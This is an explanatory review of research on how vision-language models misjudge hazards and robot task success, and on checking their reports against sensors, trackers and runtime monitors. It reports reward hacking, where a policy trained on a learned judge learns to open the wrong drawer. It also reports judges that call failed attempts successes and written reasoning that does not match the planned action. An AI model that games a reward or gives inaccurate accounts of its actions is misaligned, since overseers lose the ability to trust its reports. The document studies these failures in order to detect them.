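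A rare hazard may still be easy to see. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) separates how often a scenario occurs from whether the hazard is visible yet. It adds that recordings of other people's accidents don't always show whether the driver with the camera could have anticipated the danger.

The effects of scarce training data are harder to separate from those of a prior. When an event is rare in training, the model learns that it is unlikely but doesn't learn enough about how to respond. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether this lack of training in how to respond was the problem by briefly training ReCogDrive to brake for inserted objects. They updated only the part that plans the path and left the vision-language model unchanged. A third of the training examples had an object in the car's path, a third had one off to the side, and a third were unedited.

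Seeing the object increased ReCogDrive's rate of safe paths by 0.5 percentage points before 276 training steps and by 41.4 points after them. The increase after training was 28.1 points for standing animals, which had not appeared in this training. In unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, where only the car's reported speed was changed, the share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. In the original scenes, the model planned a path at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases, so it had not simply become more cautious everywhere.

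This is good evidence that the vision-language model already detected that the road was blocked, and that ReCogDrive lacked examples of braking. ReCogDrive's tendency to keep driving is a prior about actions rather than language.

Ordinary training seems to have strengthened that habit. Over ReCogDrive's three original training stages, its score on normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, the safety gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 3.3. Part of that fall may be because the first stage used a different method to produce the path.

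Reinforcement learning can't easily correct this habit, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model sometimes produces. When the researchers sampled 32 paths for each of 300 hazardous scenes, only 1.3% of these groups of 32 would have reinforced a safe path.

These results all concern one kind of emergency, and the planned paths never changed what the camera saw next. Other systems handle some rare situations better. On ten simulated routes with a traffic accident, *SteerVLA* (2026) reports a driving score of 86.33, compared with 68.91 for SimLingo. Ten routes are too few to show how either system would handle accidents in general.

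A model's priors can also affect which rare events are chosen for testing. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find unusual driving clips and rate their value from 1 to 10. If the model's priors lead it to describe a strange event as ordinary, that event may be left out of the test.

### Priors that overstate danger

A prior learned from text reflects how often people mention something, not how often it happens. Few people write about workers who stay a safe distance from an excavator. If half of the texts that mention workers and excavators together were about accidents, a model might start from even odds of danger on a site where the true odds were 1 to 999. This could also help explain why invented medical images tend to show disease.

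Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, gave 17 models 100 pairs of generated images, each with a real emergency and a safe scene that looked similar. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. GPT-4o caught 98% of the emergencies and flagged about 54% of the safe scenes, as calculated from its published precision and recall. (The text of the paper gives 38%, which doesn't fit those figures.)

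In most of the errors, the models recognised the objects but exaggerated the risk, for example by treating a child's shirt as a choking hazard. But all 17 models failed on the same seven safe scenes, mainly because they misread them. In one scene, they mistook a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen for a real storm. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two causes for the general tendency towards false alarms: training images that mostly show dangerous-looking things in real emergencies, and safety training that penalises misses more than false alarms.

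Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, examined the cause more closely by placing the same worker near an excavator and far from it in 355 construction scenes, then asking two models whether the machine could hit the worker. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "hazard" for 74% of the distant workers and InternVL3.5-8B for all of them. Qwen still made this error for 66% of the most distant quarter.

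Removing the worker reduced Qwen's alarms to 11%. Adding the worker at a safe distance multiplied Qwen's odds of answering "hazard" by about 4.4, while moving the worker into the danger zone multiplied them by only another 1.9. InternVL answered "hazard" even when there was no worker.

Both models had usable information about the distance. Given a random pair of one near and one far image, a linear probe ranked the two correctly 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The models' own answer scores ranked them correctly only 68% and 63% of the time, respectively.

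The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Qwen flagged 65 of 70 real violations and 62 of 70 safe scenes, so an alarm was only 1.05 times as likely in a dangerous scene as in a safe one. If one scene in 1,000 were dangerous, an alarm would raise the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 0.105%. But the distance probe also failed on these photographs, so Qwen may not have encoded the distance well enough to use it.

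Models can overstate how immediate a danger is while understating its severity. In all 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, MiniCPM-V-4.6 described the risk as immediate, or as both immediate and latent, whereas the annotators called it immediate in 41. Yet the model missed 45 of the 58 high-severity cases.

### What a question about hazards does

The question "Where is the car going?" makes the answer "straight ahead" likely, while "Is there a hazard?" may make "yes" likely for the same frame. If the second question adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" for every image, the model will miss fewer real hazards but raise more false alarms. Choi and colleagues found the opposite effect with a cautious instruction. When they told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, false alarms fell and misses rose in all four.

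Zhou measured a similar trade-off by changing how high Qwen's score had to be before its answer counted as "hazard". He also tried adjusting the model's internal vectors only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away:

| Method | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14% | 78% |
| Higher threshold | 22.5% | 64.5% |
| Adjustment guided by the distance probe | 22.5% | 42.5% |

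Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but increased misses. The guided adjustment cut false alarms much further for the same number of misses, because it used evidence about where the worker stood. It isn't ready for use on building sites, because it depends on the probe that failed on ordinary photographs. It also changed none of InternVL's answers.

Removing details from the question led to more false alarms. In a version of the test where Qwen flagged 88% of the distant workers, blanking out the words "visible worker" raised this to 99%. With all the words describing the task blanked out, it answered "hazard" for every image. Zhou suggests that the construction setting and the framing of the question were enough to evoke danger, and that the detailed wording had been reducing the number of alarms.

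Another method scores a frame by comparing it with captions of safe and dangerous scenes. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examines such a score for a car on a racetrack. Both sets of captions describe the track, so the score may change when the car leaves it, even if there is nothing nearby to hit.

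## Robot reports that a task succeeded

Asking a model whether a scene contains a hazard can push it towards "yes", and asking "Did the robot succeed?" may do the same. Robot developers ask vision-language models this question because one experiment can produce thousands of attempts, too many for people to watch. The model receives an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and a recording of the attempt, then judges whether the robot succeeded.

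### What a false "success" does

Some robots use a model's judgment of whether a task succeeded to decide whether to try again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents this as a capability of a model that plans tasks for robots. If the model wrongly reports that the robot has taken an apple off the table, the robot moves on and leaves the apple there.

Developers also use verdicts to choose training data. A failed attempt labelled "success" then becomes an example to imitate, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that the robot can't tell that the behaviour ended badly. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small Qwen model accepted too many failures when it simply answered yes or no. Keeping an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% reduced these errors.

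A third use is to score the robot. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, report that their detector recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones. For robots with three invented success rates, such a detector would give these results:

| Attempts that really succeed | Attempts judged successful | Failures among those judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 51% |
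| 50% | 58% | 21% |
| 80% | 78% | 6% |

The detector overrates the weakest robot most. If it were used to filter training data, half of the data it kept from that robot would be failures. It also makes the gap between the best and worst robots appear to be about 40 points instead of 60.

A model's verdict on whether a task succeeded can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving the highest score while the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using only a model's rewards. The rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

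### Learning to open the wrong drawer

A rising success rate doesn't rule out this problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores attempts from video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer, rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

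Training of this kind usually penalises large changes in behaviour. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of attempts open the right drawer, 15% open the wrong one and 70% achieve nothing. If the judge scores them 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and β is 0.5, both kinds of drawer opening rise to about 29%.

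Robometer looked reliable overall, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it ranked the success higher only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise.

The same problem occurred on a physical arm, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials and success from 10.8% to 17.5%. Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt on redrawn images that put every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, so moving the wrong drawer no longer earned credit. After training with that reward, the arm's wrong-drawer failures were 10.8% of trials.

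### FailBench: one question, fourteen sources

Most tests of failure detectors use recordings from a single project, so a detector may do well only on that project's robot and cameras. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the others.

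Thirteen models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The main measure is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised).

A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0.50, whatever the mix of successes and failures. The overall score weights 13 sources equally and excludes the one that contains only failures.

| Model | Type | Overall | Contact-rich assembly |
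|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
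| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The assembly recordings show an arm aligning, twisting and pushing parts on a task board. There are only 124 recordings, so even a score of 0.60 is barely distinguishable from chance. Gemma-4 scored 0.61 on the same clips in a later run, so 0.60 is not a firm upper limit. On clips of staged mistakes, such as missed grasps and misplaced objects, Gemma-4 scored 0.95. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly.

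Newer models are also less accurate on a wider range of robots than on a single type. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had balanced accuracies of 92% to 93% on one type of low-cost arm, but 74% to 79% on recordings from other laboratories and robots. The models saw only four frames per attempt, which may have lowered their scores. Chen also had a person label 200 clips that robot owners had shared publicly, and 65 were too unclear to justify a verdict of either "success" or "failure".

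### The lean towards success

To see how errors arose, Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B. The reasoning often included a doubt, but the model then answered "success" anyway. On a failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it.

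Wrong answers came with longer reasoning, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 for right ones, so the errors probably didn't come from unusually brief reasoning. Navasardyan and colleagues also say that more reasoning effort doesn't reduce the lean. Their figures can't establish this, because difficult clips may produce both longer reasoning and more errors, and the comparison didn't vary how long the model reasoned about the same clip.

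The reasoning came from one model, and the researchers inspected a small share of its errors without a fixed procedure. They say they assumed, but did not show, that the other models fail in the same way.

Some detectors are strongly biased towards answering "failure". On a source with 30 successes and 30 failures, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" for 58 of the 60 attempts, and ViFailback-8B did so nearly as often. RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

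### Why Guardian's training may not transfer

All five specialised detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they were built from. For Guardian and FailSense, the difference was at most 0.003, effectively a tie. RoboReward-8B scored 0.06 lower and ViFailback-8B 0.09 lower. Each pair received the same prompt and input, so the extra training probably caused the lower scores.

Guardian is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 36,000 examples. Pacaud and colleagues created the failure examples by altering successful attempts. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example by keeping the gripper open. In real recordings, they either changed the instruction but kept the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing appeared to have happened.

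A model can recognise many of these altered recordings by comparing object names with the picture, or by noticing that two images are identical. Neither skill helps much in detecting that a peg has stopped just short of its hole. Guardian was also trained on images taken before and after each action, whereas most FailBench sources supply video.

Guardian scored 0.85 on the FailBench source that Pacaud and colleagues had constructed by this method, and 0.74 on their own recordings of another robot. It averaged 0.60 on the other eleven sources, below the 0.64 of the model it was built from.

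FailSense shows a larger drop. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) paired videos of successful simulated attempts with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a video of a red block being lifted. The detector reached 90% accuracy on that kind of failure, but the version tested in FailBench scored 0.50.

Chen found a similar limit with real failures in the training data. After training on 52,598 recordings, RoboJev's balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on the familiar type of arm, but fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

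An imperfect detector can still be useful for retries. Pacaud and colleagues let a real robot repeat or replan a step up to three times when the detector reported a failure. These are the completed tasks out of 60 in each condition:

| Detector | Normal conditions | Objects moved or swapped by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| General model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

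Some of the gain in the second column comes from having more attempts, since even the general model's verdicts helped there. But in normal conditions, that model's verdicts made the robot perform worse, so Guardian's training did help on this robot, although the advantage didn't extend across FailBench.

### A language prior or a contact too small to see?

The visual evidence that a peg is seated may cover only a few dozen pixels. If those pixels are ambiguous, the model relies on its prior. Pacaud and colleagues note that most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, which could make "success" the default answer. The model would then tend to report success even when the peg isn't seated.

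Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether a closer view would help models judge if a task had succeeded. One model, without being told the outcome, drew a box around the region most relevant to judging it, and a second model judged the outcome from that region alone. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly tasks, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

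With Gemma-4 as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box raised the score from 0.768 to 0.784, almost as much as cropping did (0.787). Enlarging the crop gave a smaller gain, to 0.774. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from removing distractions. Enlarging a picture can't add detail that the camera didn't record, so the contact may still have been too small to see. Four of the sources had recorded force or sound, but the models received neither.

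The wording of the instruction influences verdicts too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had models score progress from 1 to 5 on 2,390 real recordings, with 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. In one example, changing "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" moved the score from one end of the scale to the other.

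The largest rewordings described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. Across these rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 30% of cases, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A single rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict only about 10% of the time. Using larger models or having models write out their reasoning didn't reliably reduce the inconsistency.

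The specialised RoboReward-8B gave contradictory verdicts on only 11% of recordings. But these recordings came from a benchmark its developers built, and its score of 0.62 in FailBench shows that consistent verdicts can still be inaccurate. The reversals also don't show a bias towards success, since wording could change a verdict in either direction.

Small contacts can't explain every error, because an empty bowl and the wrong open drawer are large and easy to see. Pacaud and colleagues traced 68% to 93% of Guardian's errors, depending on the test, to wrong descriptions of the images rather than to faulty reasoning about those descriptions. A prior could still have shaped the descriptions, as with the dominoes.

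The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each of the two causes contributes. On assembly tasks, missing visual evidence is probably the larger cause, because nearly every model is close to chance, whichever verdict it gives more often. A stronger test would pair a fully seated peg with one that stops a millimetre short and show both to people and models. Running the same instructions with black frames would measure each model's default verdict.

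### Do a robot's explanations match its actions?

Some vision-language-action models write a plan before they move. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly wrote that it should pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. Wu and colleagues had the model propose several movements, simulated their outcomes and used a vision-language model to choose the movement whose outcome best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, but the method relies on the kind of judge that FailBench found unreliable.

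Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked about 20,000 driving scenarios for agreement at five points between the images, the written reasoning and the planned path. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the judgements. The table gives two of the checks and the share of cases that passed all five:

| Training of the driving model | Description fits the scene | Path fits the stated reason | All five checks |
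|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths and consistency | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements, so some of the last gain may come from the model learning to produce outputs that Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained with the consistency reward responded correctly in both words and path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, too few to show a real difference. In one scene, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

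Even perfect agreement between a model's explanation and its action wouldn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because the model could choose the action first and then write a reason to match. Guardian's verdict agreed with its written analysis in all 300 cases that a person checked, but this only compares two pieces of the model's own text. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning and checks whether the path turns. They consider this test generally impractical to train on directly and did not use it as their measure.

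*Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a robot model to choose an action after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how far that action is from the one it chooses after all of them. A large distance means that the remaining steps mattered. When the model wrote no reasoning at all, the distance was notably small, so the written steps had changed the action relatively little. According to the paper, this is likely because the model was built from an earlier one that acted without writing any reasoning.

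## Checking a language report against independent sensors and state estimates

A robot's explanation can match its movements and still be wrong about the world, because both may rest on the same mistaken perception. Detecting such a mistake requires a measurement that the language model didn't produce, such as a radar reading or the force on the robot's wrist. State estimation turns these measurements into estimates of position, speed and contact, with a stated uncertainty. A checking program can then compare each claim in the explanation with these estimates.

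### From a sentence to claims that a sensor can test

Suppose a driving model writes, "The silver car ahead has stopped to let a pedestrian cross." The check has five steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims that can each be true or false: there is a car ahead, it is silver, it has stopped, there is a pedestrian, and the car stopped because of the pedestrian.
2. Tie each claim to an object, a place and a time. "The car ahead" becomes a particular tracked object, 23 metres away in the same lane, at the moment of the camera frame the model received.
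3. Find a sensor that can test the claim. Radar can measure the car's speed but not its colour.
4. Compare the claim with the measurement, allowing for the uncertainty of both.
5. Accept the claim, reject it or mark it unverifiable. The driver's reason for stopping will usually be unverifiable.

A language report should be split into separate claims before it is checked, because matching whole descriptions would not work. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that two captions can describe the same scene in different but equally valid words. *PDA* (2026) includes a prompt for splitting photo captions. A model fills in fixed fields for the main subject, the number of subjects, one other object, the relation between them and the scene, using only the caption and writing "unknown" for anything missing from it. A driving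 version would also need fields for position and time. The language model that splits the report can drop a "not" or add a claim, so each claim should be linked to the words it came from.

To judge whether the model read a frame correctly, the program needs the car's speed at the moment of that frame, because the model takes time to write its report. A car moving at 8.2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in about two seconds. The report "The car has stopped" could therefore be false for the frame the model saw but true by the time the model finishes writing it.

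### Comparing a claim with a tracker's estimate

Trackers often use a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first predicts the new state from the last estimate and a model of motion. Then it corrects the prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

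Suppose the filter predicts a speed of 8.0 m/s, the radar measures 8.4 m/s, and both have a variance of 0.5. K is then 0.5 and the new estimate is 8.2 m/s. Its variance is (1 − K) × 0.5 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5 m/s.

To test a claim against this estimate, the program computes

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν,

where ν is the difference between the claim and the estimate, and S is the covariance matrix of that difference, which describes how large it should typically be if the claim is true. For a single quantity, this is just ν²/S. If the report says the car has stopped, the claimed speed is zero and

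d² = (0 − 8.2)² / 0.5² ≈ 269.

For a true claim with normally distributed errors, d² stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases, so the program rejects this claim.

A vaguer claim, such as "about 30 km/h" (8.3 m/s), adds its own variance to S. If such phrases are typically off by 1.5 m/s, S is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, and d² is about 0.01.

A low d² doesn't prove a claim, though. If the tracker's standard deviation were 5 m/s, "stopped" would pass with a d² of 2.7, even though the best estimate would still be 8.2 m/s. Before accepting "stopped", the program should check that the tracker can rule out the speeds that would make the claim false, and treat the claim as unverifiable if it can't.

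The matrix form matters when a claim covers two quantities whose errors are correlated. Suppose a report's distance and speed for a car each differ from the estimate by one standard deviation, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Testing distance and speed separately would pass the report whether each value was too high or too low. In the joint test, d² is 1.1 if both values are above the estimates, but 20 if one is above and the other below, which exceeds the 95% threshold of 5.99 for two quantities.

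The test can also reject true claims. At the 95% threshold, it has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one claim in a report with 20 true, independently tested claims. Raising the threshold to about 9.1 lowers that chance to 5% and still easily rejects the stopped-car claim.

A worse problem occurs when the tracker has switched to the car in the next lane, which can produce an enormous d² for a correct report. S may also be too small. Computing d² between the filter's own predictions and each new measurement can reveal this. For a single quantity, d² should average about 1, and an average of 4 means the real errors are about twice as large as S implies.

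### Why the second source has to fail for different reasons

Suppose a model's yes-or-no report is wrong 10% of the time and a detector is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. Now suppose that fog defeats both in 2% of cases, while their overall error rates stay the same. The remaining errors, 8% and 3% of all cases, fall in the other 98%, where they coincide only by chance:

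0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 / 0.98) × (0.03 / 0.98) ≈ 2.2%.

| | Independent errors | Fog defeats both in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| They disagree | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The shared cause makes the two sources agree more often, but that agreement is less reliable, so a high rate of agreement is a poor reason to trust a check.

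A second language model may add little for the same reason. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues' three-model vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model, at about three times the cost. If the three models had made independent errors at their pooled rates, the vote would have scored about 0.82. (The 0.76 appears to pool all attempts, whereas the best overall score of 0.77 given earlier averages over sources.)

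Navasardyan and colleagues also measured how much two models' errors overlapped, by dividing the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. They take the average of 0.28 as a sign that the models perceive or know different things. But the overlap for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B was 0.27, higher than the roughly 0.14 that independent errors would have given. Two of the specialised detectors had an overlap of 0.82 because both nearly always answered "failure", so their agreement provided almost no evidence.

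Two language models given the same recording both lack whatever it failed to capture, and they may have similar priors. An object detector that uses the same camera doesn't share the language prior, but it can fail in the same glare or fog. Radar has different weaknesses. A language model attached to a world model's encoder also doesn't provide independent evidence of what the encoder represents, because of the attribution problem that Liu describes.

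### Checking descriptions of the road

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two errors in driving descriptions. A model can describe a road user who isn't there, which may make the car slow down unnecessarily, or miss one who is, which could be disastrous. A conventional detector can check for both errors, but only for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, which may not include a mattress on the road.

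Theodoridis and colleagues inserted stationary cars into driving scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 usually failed to report that the cars were stationary. Even a good detector could check only part of such a report, because it could confirm that there was a car but could not measure its speed from a single image. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could supply the speed. If each position is accurate to 0.1 metres and the scans are half a second apart, the speed has a standard deviation of about 0.28 m/s, which is easily small enough to distinguish a parked car from one moving at 8 m/s.

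Which source can check a report depends on what the report claims. Yu and colleagues found a case where their model described a construction site that didn't exist. Lidar could show whether there were solid objects where the site's barriers would be, and a current map might list roadworks. *A Low-Rank Method* suggests using high-definition maps, traffic-rule databases and past sensor data for such checks.

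Yu and colleagues propose using lidar differently, to improve the image features that the language model receives. They leave this to future work and note that these models aren't naturally compatible with lidar data. Using lidar this way might produce better reports, but the lidar would then no longer be a fully independent check on them.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a driving model's written reasoning with its planned path. Its best monitor, which accounts for lanes, reached an F1 score of 0.82 at detecting mismatches, compared with 0.38 for simple rules. Those scores cover only cases where people had already judged the reasoning reliable, and a car on the road has no such labels. In two sets of examples, 17 of 24 unsafe paths contradicted the reasoning. The other seven didn't, so a correct mismatch check would not flag them. Checking some claims also requires more than the car's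 own path, since "keep distance" depends on where the other vehicle is.

### What force, touch and joint sensors can settle

A robot arm has sensors for the contacts that a camera often can't resolve. *Contact Harness* (2026) and *Physical AI* (2026) describe what each can and cannot establish:

| Source | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Whether the peg is aligned and how deep it is | How much force the contact involves |
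| Gripper opening and motor current | Whether the gripper has probably closed on something | Whether the grasp is stable |
| Force and torque at the wrist | Whether something is pushing on the tool, how hard and in which direction | What is touching it, and where |
| Difference between commanded and measured position | Whether contact has blocked the movement | Whether the peg is in its hole or stuck on the rim |
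| Touch sensors in the fingertips | Contact at each fingertip | Contact anywhere else on the hand |

Cameras detect contact poorly when the hand hides it. In *NoContactNoWorries* (2026), a model that estimated fingertip contact from images alone had an F1 score of 0.79 when the contact was visible and 0.51 when it was hidden.

Touch sensors also miss some contact. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) analysed 10,000 attempts by a robot hand to grasp an object. Some grasps succeeded although the sensors had registered contact at only one fingertip or none, because another part of the hand supported the object or the contact was too light to register. A rule that predicted success only when the thumb and one other finger registered contact did worse than every trained model that used touch alone. The best of these models was right in 82.6% of cases, compared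 with 52.9% for always giving the more common answer. It used readings from the whole grasp, while a model that used readings from a single moment was right in 78.6% of cases.

For a claim such as "the plug is in", the forces during insertion may be more informative than the final picture. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct the force, torque and joint signals of normal runs. The networks reconstruct unusual signals poorly, so a large error suggests something has gone wrong. For plug insertion and screwing, the method rated a random failed run as more anomalous than a random normal one over 96% of the time. The failures included misaligned plugs, connectors of the wrong size and missing screws.

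This is far better than the near-chance results of vision-language models on FailBench's assembly clips, but each network was trained on normal runs of the same task on the same robot. The method also detects unusual events rather than failures as such, so someone bumping the arm would trigger an alarm even if the plug ended up in place. For polishing, it reliably detected only severe failures.

An experiment with a simulated two-armed robot in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* gives a less favourable result for joint sensors. The robot's own check had marked 500 cube transfers and 500 peg insertions as successful, but 238 of the transfers and 159 of the insertions had failed. Two kinds of detector then looked for these failures in held-out attempts:

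| Task | Failures found from joint speeds | Failures found from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

The joint detector also rejected 19% of the real successes on insertion, and a version with force data was not measurably better. These figures are optimistic because the simulation had no sensor noise and the useful differences in joint speed were only about one part in a thousand.

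The image detector used only the object's position and area in the picture, which a program found by colour, with no language model involved. A simple measurement can therefore be a good check on a report when the camera has a clear view, although a half-hidden peg in real pictures would be harder to measure.

*ProTracer* (2026) instead converts signals from the gripper and arm into text that helps a vision-language model diagnose a failure. This gives the model evidence the video lacks. But if the model writes that the gripper was closed, the gripper signal can't independently confirm the statement, because the model may have copied it from that signal. A program that checks the report needs at least one measurement that the model never received.

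### Monitors that watch the robot's policy

A robot's policy is the network that chooses its movements. Some monitors use the policy's internal vectors or planned movements to predict whether an attempt will fail. These monitors don't check a report's individual claims, but an alarm is a reason to doubt a report that everything is going well.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example called Sentinel. The robot policies it monitors plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing them, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel adds up how much the overlapping parts differ, which catches a robot that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. It also uses a vision-language model to check the video for lack of progress.

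Sentinel correctly classified 19 of 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair. It caught all ten failures, compared with eight for the consistency measure alone, and raised one false alarm. In simulated tasks where the policy steadily did the wrong thing, the consistency measure alone caught 44% of failures, and adding the vision-language model, GPT-4o, raised this to 93%. The consistency measure may therefore miss a robot smoothly putting an apple in the wrong bowl, and detecting the mistake again depends on the vision-language model. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer.

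FIPER, from Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, looks for two warning signs:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** One network learns, from successful attempts, to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The two outputs differ more on observations unlike those in training.
- **Uncertain movements.** The policy proposes many possible next movements for the same observation, and FIPER measures their entropy. Two tight clusters, such as passing on the left and passing on the right, are acceptable, while a wide scatter is a warning.

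FIPER adds up each score over recent moments and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. These are average results over three simulated and two real tasks:

| Alarm rule | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Simple time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Both signs | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either sign | Simple time-varying | 100% | 5% |
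| Either sign | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% |

The first two rules have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but suit different uses. If one attempt in ten fails, more than three quarters of the first rule's alarms are false.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the last-layer vectors of vision-language-action models, using both successful and failed attempts. On simulated tasks not seen in training, the network ranked a random failure above a random success 78% of the time. On unseen tasks with a real arm, it did so at most 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In one set of simulated tasks, successful attempts ended early while failures ran to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted time would have separated them perfectly. The evaluation therefore cut all attempts at the same task to the same length.

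SAFE reads the same vectors that drive the policy, so if the policy's encoder doesn't register that a peg stopped a millimetre short, SAFE probably won't either.

### Conformal thresholds and changed conditions

All three monitors need a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets one from successful attempts alone. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful attempts and the monitor records the highest score in each. The threshold is the largest of these 19 scores. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 attempts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

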